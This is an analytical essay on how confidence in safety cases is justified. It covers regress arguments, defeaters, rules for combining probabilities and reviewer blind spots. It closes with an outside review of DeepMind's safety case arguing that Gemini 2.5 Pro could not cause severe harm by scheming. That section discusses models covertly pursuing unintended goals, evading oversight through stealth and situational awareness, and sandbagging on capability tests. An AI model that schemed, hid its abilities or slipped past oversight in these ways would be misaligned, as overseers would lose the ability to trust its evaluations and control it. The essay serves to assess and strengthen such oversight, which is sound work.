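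In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) allow a vague doubt to start an inquiry, but they require the reviewer to then either dismiss it or sharpen it into a specific defeater.

An unchecked check still isn't as good as a checked one. If past audits found a serious misreading in one report out of twenty, an unaudited report has roughly a 5% chance of containing one. The lack of an audit doesn't raise that estimate, though evidence of the reviewer's earlier mistakes would. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms for about eleven months, and checking the platforms would have been worthwhile even though apparently nobody had a specific reason to suspect the filters.

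A 5% chance of a serious misreading may be tolerable for a trial with fifty employees, but not for the public release of a model that could help people build weapons. For that release, the board should pay for the audit. Whether a further check is necessary therefore depends on the stakes and the known rate of error. Premise 4 is false because it requires a further check whatever the stakes.

### Premise 5: assumption, circle and endless chain

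The options in premise 5 are ancient. Alston quotes Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of about the second century AD, on how people could agree on a test for truth. If they assume one, the sceptic won't allow it. If they defend it by some other test, he asks for a test of that one, and they either go on for ever or argue in a circle. Philosophers often call these three options Agrippa's trilemma, after an earlier sceptic. Each has its defenders, and each resembles something safety engineers already do.

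Foundationalists hold that the regress ends in unchecked beliefs, which are justified without support from other beliefs and on which everything else rests. Roderick Chisholm, one of Alston's main targets, gave the example of a man who believes that Albuquerque is in New Mexico. According to Chisholm, the man is justified in thinking that he has this belief simply because he has it.

The foundations of a safety case are its evidential steps, which connect the argument to the evidence, and the assumptions its author states openly. Rushby writes of the assumptions that the author lists as sufficient that "this is where we make our stand".

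The usual objection is that the stopping point is arbitrary. Any reason to think the foundations are true would be a further support, so the chain wouldn't have ended, and without such a reason the author might as well have stopped anywhere. Alston's answer to premise 3 applies here too, since a foundation can be justified without anyone having argued that it is.

A more practical difficulty is that the safest foundations support few conclusions. Alston notes that philosophers who admitted only beliefs about their own states of mind could never rebuild the rest of knowledge from them. A safety case that admitted only indisputable facts would have the same problem. Everyone can agree that the log shows 9 of 40 exercises solved, but the top claim also depends on judging that the exercises resemble real attacks, which is the kind of judgement reviewers argue about.

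Coherentists think beliefs can be justified by fitting together, like the entries in a crossword, so justification doesn't have to run in a line. METR's agreement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research was justified in a somewhat similar way. It rested on METR's own tests, months of public use and details Anthropic had supplied privately, and each made the others easier to believe.

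Critics reply that an account can be perfectly coherent and still be false. Two reviewers who vouch only for each other add no support, and neither does a developer whose only evidence of its reliability is its own record. Rushby lets an author interpret a piece of evidence by assuming that other claims in the case are true, but only claims that come earlier in the diagram, so that no two claims support each other.

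Agreement between lines of evidence is worth more when they are independent. Hawkins and colleagues advise authors to check whether several lines of argument share an underlying weakness. If the volunteers' trials and an outside firm's trials both used exercises from the same textbook, their results would agree even if the textbook left out the attacks that matter.

Infinitists accept the endless chain. The best known is Peter Klein, whose 1971 paper is among those Rushby cites for the idea of indefeasibility. In a 1999 article, Klein argued that a belief is justified only if an endless supply of new reasons is available for it. In his view, a person only has to give as many reasons as the occasion calls for, and each one makes the belief better justified, though never finally settled.

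The closest thing in engineering is a safety case that stays open. Diemert's *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026) treats assurance as necessary both before a system goes into use and while it is running, especially for systems that depend on AI. Anthropic's promise of a new Risk Report every three to six months is a little like this.

One objection to infinitism is that a board has to decide on a particular day, with finitely many reasons in front of it. Another is that an endless series is easy to invent. A dishonest developer could claim that a second reviewer had approved the first, a third the second, and so on without limit, even if none of them existed. Klein would say that such reasons are not available. But then the justification comes mostly from whatever makes a reason genuine, and very little from the length of the series. An endless chain isn't always hopeless, though,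 since under some conditions the probability of the claim at the top still settles on a definite value.

Of the three replies, foundationalism is closest to what a board does when it decides, because a safety case has to stop somewhere. Comparing separate lines of evidence can show that the case stopped at a claim it should not have relied on, and keeping the case open lets the board correct this later. This would not satisfy Sextus, who wanted a stopping point that no one could question, but a decision to run a reactor or release a model has never required one.

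### Carroll's regress

A developer might hope to avoid all this by writing everything down, including the rule behind every step. Lewis Carroll, the Oxford logician who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, showed why that can't work. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the Tortoise accept two statements from Euclid's geometry:

(A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.

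(B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third thing.

The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them. Achilles therefore asks it to accept a third statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write C in his notebook, and then points out that it can accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. So Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator comes back some months later, the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

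According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in print during his lifetime, but it is now a classic of the philosophy of logic. On a common reading, given in Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox*, a reasoner can't draw a conclusion from statements alone and also needs rules of inference. Writing a rule down as another statement makes it a premise, and the reasoner needs a further rule to reason from it.

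Suppose the Tortoise reviews the safety case for the chat assistant. It accepts that the model gives no material help in finding weaknesses (A) and none in exploiting them (B), but it won't accept the top claim. The developer adds C: if A and B are true, the model gives attackers no material help. Unlike in the Euclid example, C is worth adding here because it might be false, and a reviewer can challenge it once it is written down. C depends on whether a model could help attackers in other ways, and it probably could, for example by writing fraudulent emails.

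If the Tortoise then accepts A, B and C but still demands D, the developer should stop adding entries to the safety case. D could not be false, so the Tortoise is declining to draw a conclusion rather than doubting anything about the model or the trials, and no further entry will change that.

Rushby's method stops at the same point. Once every assumption that a reasoning step needs is stated as a claim like C, with its own evidence, Rushby treats the step as an axiom.

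Premise 3 has a similar flaw. Suppose a check counts only when the board adds the belief that the check was sound. The board must still draw a conclusion from that belief and the belief that the case passed the check. If that inference also counts only when the board adds a belief that it is sound, the board will have to keep adding beliefs without end, as Achilles kept adding premises to his notebook.

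### Separate arguments for confidence

Safety engineers have faced the problem of endless additions in practice. Hawkins and colleagues complained that people writing safety cases included anything that might be relevant to safety, which led to "voluminous, rambling, ad infinitum arguments". They proposed splitting the case in two. The safety argument contains only claims about the system, its hazards and how the designers have dealt with them. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument.

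The two join at marked points, which occur where sub-claims support a claim, where the argument takes some background for granted, such as a list of hazards, and where a claim rests on evidence. At each point, the author gives reasons to think the step is right, identifies the remaining gaps in knowledge, and explains why those gaps are no cause for concern. For the insulin pump, one of these points concerns whether the list of credible hazards is complete. A missing hazard could invalidate the whole case, however well the designers had dealt with the others.

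A confidence argument is a written higher-order check, so anyone who accepts premises 3 and 4 would ask for a confidence argument about the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues don't offer one. They stop adding supporting claims once "no reasonable observer would deny" that an item counts as positive evidence. This standard is easy to meet, because hardly anyone would deny that the volunteers' scores were *some* evidence about the chat assistant.

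The method therefore relies mostly on the argument that the remaining gaps don't matter. In that argument, the authors accept that one could often keep gathering evidence forever, and they let the effort spent on a gap depend on its risk. They also concede that whoever writes a large case may have to choose which steps get a confidence argument at all. That choice requires good judgement, which the method doesn't provide.

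*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) disputes the need for a second argument, on the grounds that people who have justified confidence in each premise and in the step from the premises to the conclusion already have justified confidence in the conclusion. Alston makes much the same point. This view is right about what makes a conclusion justified, but a reviewer still has to find the weak steps, and a separate list of reasons makes that easier.

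In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) adopted the separate argument but changed its contents. (This is Ari Klein, not the infinitist.) Following Francis Bacon and the twentieth-century philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, they hold that confidence in a claim grows as reasons to doubt it are identified and removed. Whoever writes the argument lists these reasons, called defeaters, and reports how many have been removed.

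Their example is a small program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains a gross error, meaning one that makes the block fail every time it runs. The evidence is one successful test, which ran three of the blocks.

| What the defeater attacks | Defeaters in the example | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Block 1, 2, 3 or 4 contains a gross error. | 3 of 4 |
| The rule linking evidence to claim | The rule might fail in some conditions. | 1 of 1 |
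| The evidence | The test was marked wrongly, it was run on another version, or the record of which blocks ran is wrong. | 0 of 3 |

The total is 4/8, meaning that four known doubts are gone and four remain. Goodenough and colleagues insist that it is not a half. By contrast, if each block had a one in a thousand chance of a gross error, the probability that the program had no such errors would be 99.6% before the test and 99.9% afterwards. They think 4/8 better explains *why* someone should feel more confident after the test.

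The score also depends on how the argument is structured. This program has only two possible paths. An argument made path by path would have two defeaters aimed at the claim instead of four, and the same test would remove one of them, for a score of 1/2 instead of 3/4. The authors therefore warn against comparing scores between arguments.

This method stops when no doubts are left on the list. Goodenough and colleagues grant that one could in principle always add more, but point out that at any given time people have identified only finitely many. This is a sensible answer to the regress. It rejects premise 4, since a doubt that nobody can state doesn't have to be removed.

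The drawback is that a shorter list of defeaters can produce a higher score. Suppose the chat assistant's developer has dealt with the email and skilled-attacker defeaters but not with sandbagging, so the score is 2/3. A reviewer who had never heard of sandbagging would report 2/2, which means total confidence in this system.

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, tried this kind of search on a published safety case for a pump that delivers pain relief. The case was an unfinished research example with more than 600 elements. Because doubts multiply easily, Jarzębowicz and Wardziński had the reviewer record only defeaters he or she found credible. The reviewer ended with 127. The reviewer began with a checklist of five types of defeater but soon found that searching the argument freely worked better.

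Engineers have taken up both ideas. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which defines a widely used graphical notation for safety cases, added marked points and a way to show challenges. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) lists six argument notations that now have a place for doubts. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical machines, reports that it removed doubts in this way for a 2018 certification. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins argues that a better process for writing safety cases would help more than new notations and tools.

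Neither method measures how much doubt remains where it stops. Hawkins and colleagues leave numbers to those who find them useful, and a score of 4/8 doesn't show how likely the other four defeaters are. A board might have a case that ultimately rests on a word processor, a record of software versions and a reviewer's reputation. Trusting each of these without a further check may be reasonable, but the board also needs to know how likely it is that at least one of them is wrong.

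## How doubt adds up over a chain of checks

Suppose the board is 99% confident in the word processor, 98% confident in the record of software versions and 95% confident in the reviewer, and the case needs all three to be right. If errors in the three are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 92.2%. If the board doesn't know how the errors are related, it can add up the doubts instead. They come to 1% + 2% + 5% = 8%, so the board can still be at least 92% confident that all three are right.

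Engineers call these calculations the product rule and the sum of doubts. For a claim that needs n sub-claims, held with confidence c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, they are:

- Product: c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
- Sum of doubts: 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)], or zero if this comes out negative

Multiplying the probabilities of the sub-claims gives the exact probability that all of them are true if they are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the others. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a minimum for that probability, however the sub-claims are related.

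In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of an AI safety case, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring had to detect the attack within a day, staff had to update the safety case within five more, and the company had to shut the model down within a day of the safety case's top claim becoming false. With the conditions attached to each step, this part had seven components. They gave the three items of evidence illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, and allowed for some doubt about the conditions. The product rule gave about 20% confidence in the claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

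Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer would need to be in each component to be 95% confident in the claim. If confidence were equal across components, each would need 99.27% under the product rule or 99.29% under the sum of doubts. They thought this would be extremely difficult to reach for any component. A full safety case is also much bigger. If it had 70 independent components, 99.3% confidence in each would give only 61% overall, and reaching 95% would take about 99.93% for each.

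Both rules would lower a safety case's score when a developer splits a vague step into five well-examined ones, because the case then contains more claims. This is a reason to suspect the rules, since the split has probably improved the case. Answering the regress by adding checks would also seem to reduce confidence, because each claim that a check was sound is one more number to multiply.

### Different rules for different arguments

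Bloomfield and Rushby proposed the two rules, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they stopped recommending them for general use. They object that the results are always very low by the top of a case and hardly depend on the argument. An author may give several sub-claims because the conclusion needs all of them, or because each supports the conclusion in a different way. In the second situation, an extra sub-claim should raise confidence.

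The new method starts from all the scenarios in which a claim would be false. Each sub-claim eliminates some of these, and the right calculation depends on how much the eliminated scenarios overlap. Suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing makes them 95% confident of this, and static analysis, in which a tool inspects the code without running it, makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both have missed a problem is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

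The table applies Bloomfield and Rushby's rules to three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the sub-claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Product | 61.2% |
| All needed, each building on the last | 90%, then 89% given the first, then 95% given both | 76.1% |
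| Each covers a third of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| They cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the concerns | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| One covers everything the others do | Highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, independently | 1 − product of doubts | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can therefore justify anything from 55% to 99.7%. Choosing the right row matters far more than whether a sub-claim deserves 85% or 87%, and that choice is itself a claim that needs defending. The seven-day example belongs in the third row, because shutting the model down in time depends on noticing the attack first. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the old product rule is correct in this case, since the estimates already assume that the earlier steps worked.

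Averaging confidence across sub-claims can overstate confidence in the top claim. Suppose a board is 90% confident that the chat assistant gives no material help in finding weaknesses and 90% confident that it gives none in exploiting them. The average is 90%, but the top claim is false if either sub-claim is false, so if the sub-claims are independent, the board should be only 81% confident in the top claim. The average measures how much of the total concern the developer has dealt with. It equals the probability of the top claim only if a single part turns out to determine whether that claim is true, as when each part covers a different operating condition and the system will meet just one of them.

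Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply each result by the assessor's confidence that the argument step is appropriate. In the example of the unreachable code, they suppose 90% confidence that testing and static analysis are diverse enough, which lowers 99.5% to about 89.5%, below the 95% the engineers had from testing alone. The multiplication leaves out the possibility that the two methods overlap and the program is fine anyway. If they overlap completely, the engineers still have the 95% from testing, so a fairer figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Leaving out what happens when a support fails is a common reason long chains of reasoning look weaker than they are.

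### Can anyone trust the numbers?

Some safety engineers would rather not put numbers on confidence at all. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published methods and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible answers. They had no suitable worked example to adapt for the other three.

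One of the nine methods scored how well the evidence supported a claim. In an argument covering 21 hazards, the claim that the system was safe scored 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that mostly counted against the claim, but the score fell only to 0.765 because the 20 good results masked the bad one. Next, they relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, and the score dropped to 0.079 even though the system hadn't changed.

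Another method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When the assessor's confidence in the list was only 0.1%, the method still gave 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would not make these mistakes. An assessor must judge whether the argument is logically sound and deal with its defeaters before assigning numbers, so a case with strong evidence against one of its claims would fail before any calculation. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so if the list deserves 85% confidence, the result would be 76.5%.

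This is a good answer to the counterexamples, but it depends mostly on the earlier judgement. If the assessor wrongly accepts a weak claim about one hazard among twenty, an average will still hide it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running the old, pessimistic rules alongside the new ones, because a single low number sharply lowers the old rules' result and shows where to look.

Graydon and Holloway also objected that nobody has a trustworthy source for the numbers that go into the formulas, a problem better formulas can't solve. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates less subjective by having language models act as a panel of experts, so that another team could reproduce the result. Reproducibility is useful, but it doesn't make the estimates right. As Graydon and Holloway had observed, a method that always gives medium confidence is also reproducible. They wanted experiments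 or historical studies showing that high-scoring systems have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby answer with worked examples, which can't show whether they do.

Without such studies, a board has little reason to treat 95% as a pass mark. It can still use the calculations to find which doubt lowers the total most, and to see how the total would change if an assumption of independence were wrong. Confidence stated in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that American officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. They also mention the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on reassuring risk figures while their engineers worried about the seals.

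### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety case may also contain a number of its own, such as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. That number assumes that the argument behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

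The safety case gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a million, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1%. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, of which about 10 in a million comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Halving the chance of a flaw would lower the total to about 6 in a million, while a new safeguard that cut the stated risk by 90% would lower it only to about 10 in a million.

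A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Longer arguments have more steps that could contain errors. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, used around 30 steps to put the risk of a particular catastrophe below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

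The collider's safety argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the calculation and still found the risk to be tiny, so the collider had apparently been safe despite the flaw in the argument.

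For that reason, P(X | not A) matters as much as the chance of a flaw, and it is usually harder to estimate. METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave it grounds to think the risk low even without Anthropic's argument. A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can also provide such grounds. Ord and colleagues give the example of a paper on whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. The paper's first argument was that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. If that was wrong, the black hole would probably keep its electric charge, in which case any danger would already have been seen in nature. If that was wrong too, the survival of certain dense stars showed that the black hole would consume the Earth too slowly to matter.

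The formula also leads to a regress. Ord and colleagues concede that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, since that "would require an additional higher-level argument". Their own paper could be mistaken too, but they calculate how much that would matter. In one of their examples, they revise a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure should stand. The combined estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. Even this much doubt about the correction lowers the revised estimate only tenfold, leaving it a hundred times the report's. People can therefore learn from a higher-order check without first settling every question about it.

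### Repeated review and common blind spots

Having more than one person review a safety case can reduce the chance that a flawed argument is accepted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 safety cases are flawed, and a reviewer catches 70% of the flawed cases and passes all the sound ones. After one review, 60 flawed cases and 800 sound ones remain, so 7.0% of the cases that passed are flawed. If a second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, she catches 70% of the remaining 60, which leaves 18. A third such reviewer leaves about 5.

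Now suppose that 50 of the 200 flawed cases have a flaw that no reviewer would see, perhaps because all the reviewers learned the subject from the same textbook. The first reviewer still catches 140 cases, so she catches 140 of the 150 whose flaws are visible. The second reviewer catches nearly all of the 10 visible ones that remain, but the other 50 will pass any number of reviews.

| Reviews passed | Cases still flawed, independent reviewers | Cases still flawed, common blind spot |
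|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Without limit | Approaches 0% | Never below 5.9% |

The two situations look the same after one review but differ at the second. An independent second reviewer would reject 42 of the 860 cases that reached her, or about 5%. With the blind spot, she would reject only 9, or about 1%. A board could take the lower rate as a sign that the first review was thorough, when the second reviewer may be missing the same things as the first.

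The best-known evidence that independent work can share mistakes comes from programming. Some engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately, running them together and taking a majority vote. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two American universities. The students all worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

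Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when about 126 would have been expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

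Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. Program 3, from the University of Virginia, failed 2,297 tests, and program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two of the same tests, but they did so on 325. Program 20 also failed all 323 tests that program 8, another Virginia program, failed.

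The shared mistakes tended to be subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two arrangements. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves common misunderstandings. If the same is true of safety cases, the flaws that survive a first review will disproportionately be ones a second reviewer would also miss.

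The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that the result would hold for every program. Advocates of the voting method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating what they had done in it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably not have reduced the shared failures by much. The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easier to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with producing many versions from one specification.

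The results support the common blind spot only up to a point. Mistakes clustered, but no more than eight of the 27 programs failed any one test, so a vote among all of them would have been right every time. With this kind of clustering, adding reviewers still reduces doubt, but more slowly than the independent column of the table implies. The experiment could not have revealed the more extreme case of a flaw that every reviewer misses, because if all 27 programs and the reference program had shared a fault, their answers would have matched. Knight and Leveson thought such a shared fault very unlikely.

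Developers also cannot easily show that checks fail independently when the stakes are highest. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, because the shared failures that matter would be too rare to observe. A board with two favourable reviews of a dangerous model has a similar problem. It can multiply the reviewers' error rates only if it assumes, without having observed it, that their errors are independent.

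### Endless chains

Even an endless series of checks doesn't necessarily reduce confidence to zero. The philosopher C. I. Lewis thought it would, because each probability would depend on another and they would all multiply together. If each check holds with probability 0.95, ten checks give about 60% and a hundred give less than 1%. Hans Reichenbach objected that Lewis had left out the probability that a claim is true even though the support for it fails.

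Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson took up this debate in their work on infinite chains of reasons, including *Fading Foundations* (2017). Applied to safety cases, let p(0) be the probability that the case is sound, p(1) the probability that the review of it was sound, p(2) the probability that the check on the review was sound, and so on. Let a be the probability that an item in the chain is sound if the check on it was sound, and b the probability that it is sound if the check wasn't. Then

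p(n) = a p(n+1) + b [1 − p(n+1)] = b + (a − b) p(n+1).

This is the formula for flawed arguments again, used once for every link. Lewis's version is what remains when b is zero.

Suppose a is 0.95 and b is 0.30, so an item whose check is unsound still has a 30% chance of being sound. Each step up the chain multiplies the next check's influence on p(0) by a − b, or 0.65. After enough steps that influence is negligible, and p(0) settles at b / (1 − a + b) = 0.30 / 0.35, or about 85.7%.

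| Last check considered | p(0) if that check was certainly unsound | p(0) if it was certainly sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30.0% | 95.0% |
| 5th | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| 10th | 84.6% | 85.9% |

So the difference between a worthless tenth check and a perfect one is about 1.3 percentage points. Peijnenburg and Atkinson call this effect "fading foundations", because the starting point of a chain matters less as the chain gets longer.

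The influence of distant checks fades slowly when each item depends heavily on the check above it. With a at 0.999 and b at 0.01, the tenth check could still move the result by about 90 percentage points. A long chain therefore offers little extra protection if a single failure ruins everything below it.

The result also assumes the values of a and b, which a defender of the regress can challenge. Someone must have a reason to believe that they are 0.95 and 0.30. That reason might be a record of past reviews and how they turned out, but then the record supports the 85.7%, and the endless chain adds little. If the board instead needs a further argument for a and b, and another for the numbers in that argument, it has a new regress.

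Several philosophers have raised related objections. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* examines the grounds on which people would hold the beliefs in Peijnenburg and Atkinson's examples and finds no reason to say that an infinite regress justifies them. *Probabilistic Regresses and the Availability Problem for Infinitism* (2014) grants that the mathematics is instructive but doubts that it explains how an infinite chain could serve as anyone's reasons. *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support* (2018) argues that the result is compatible with justification having foundations.

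These objections are persuasive against the idea that an endless chain could justify a safety case by itself. But they don't show that an endless chain must destroy confidence, because that claim depends on setting b to zero, which needs as much support as any other value. For a board, the values of a and b matter more than the remote checks. If a were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the result would fall from 85.7% to 81.1%, a larger change than the tenth check could make.

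## What outside reviews of AI safety cases have found

How much a board can rely on a review depends on how good reviewers are at finding flaws. For AI safety cases, the evidence so far is a few published reviews. The most detailed cover one safety case from Google DeepMind and a series of reports from Anthropic. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had little information beyond a published paper, while METR, which reviewed Anthropic's reports, could question Anthropic's staff.

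### The DeepMind case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a model with such goals would need both stealth, at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is working.
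2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how a team of six reviewed this case. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Some had never worked on a safety case before. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield had developed with Rushby. DeepMind clarified the case's top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the team worked from what the company had published.

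After some training in the method, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked what the case covered, drew up its own model of the system, and identified four ways an AI model used inside the company might do severe harm. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every element, and criticised each other's findings. The team also weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case fails.

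### Does severe harm need stealth?

If part 1 of the argument is wrong, tests of stealth and awareness can't show that the model is safe. DeepMind argued that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so. It labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees. To support the claim that a model would also need awareness, DeepMind appealed to expert consensus and cited two sources. The reviewers thought these showed only that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

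The reviewers also looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a routine change got past ordinary controls even though nobody was hiding anything.

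CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim about people. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because it lost less than $500 million, and the reviewers' threshold for severe harm was $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They had to set their own threshold because DeepMind's paper didn't give one. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and it could reply that even CrowdStrike falls short of this.

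DeepMind could also point out that both events were accidents, while its paper is about scheming. But if a careless change can do billions of dollars' worth of damage without concealment, a deliberate one might too, and then it isn't clear why a model would need the stealth of the best humans. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram, read literally, also covers every way a misaligned model might cause severe harm, not just scheming.

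The word "both" also makes the safety case easier to prove, because DeepMind has to show only that the model lacks one of the two abilities. If DeepMind were 90% confident that the model lacked the stealth and 90% confident that it lacked the awareness, and the two were independent, it could be 99% confident that the model lacked at least one. The reviewers thought either ability might be enough by itself, since people might, for example, tell the model what it would otherwise have to work out about its situation. They recommended that DeepMind show that both were missing, but on the same numbers it could be only 81% confident of that. Even showing that both were missing would not rule out accidents, which the reviewers thought could happen without either ability.

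### Narrow claims and broad ones

For part 2, DeepMind relied on tests in which the model attempted tasks that stand in for real stealth and awareness. The reviewers asked whether the results would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the question behind Rushby's measure of evidence. They published grades instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The grades were strong, moderate or weak confirmation, neutral, and disconfirmation.

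| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grade |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks such stealth in actual use. | Weak confirmation |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that DeepMind's tasks measure. | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in actual use. | Weak confirmation |

The safety case needs the broad claims, but the evidence for them is weak, partly because DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself. In use, the model might be connected to other software and have access to company systems. The two reviewers found that grading made them examine the evidence more closely, but said the results were not directly useful.

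In the counter-case about the tests, the reviewers objected that DeepMind had not proved the absence of sandbagging. This is a demanding standard, since there may be no way to prove it at present. More fundamentally, they doubt that tests of behaviour can ever be enough, without other evidence, for a decision with this much at stake. In another counter-case, they argued that DeepMind had not specified what its human oversight consisted of, and that models differ from employees in speed and scale. The remaining counter-case was about the company. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, engineers must show that the organisation and its processes can be relied on, as well as testing the product, but DeepMind's case did not address this.

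### What the reviewers could not determine

The published material left out several basic facts. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and software around it, or whether DeepMind had unpublished hazard analyses.

The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case had informed any decision, such as the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or was a piece of research. DeepMind cited it in the model card, the public document describing the model, but called its approach to misalignment exploratory in a later version of its safety framework.

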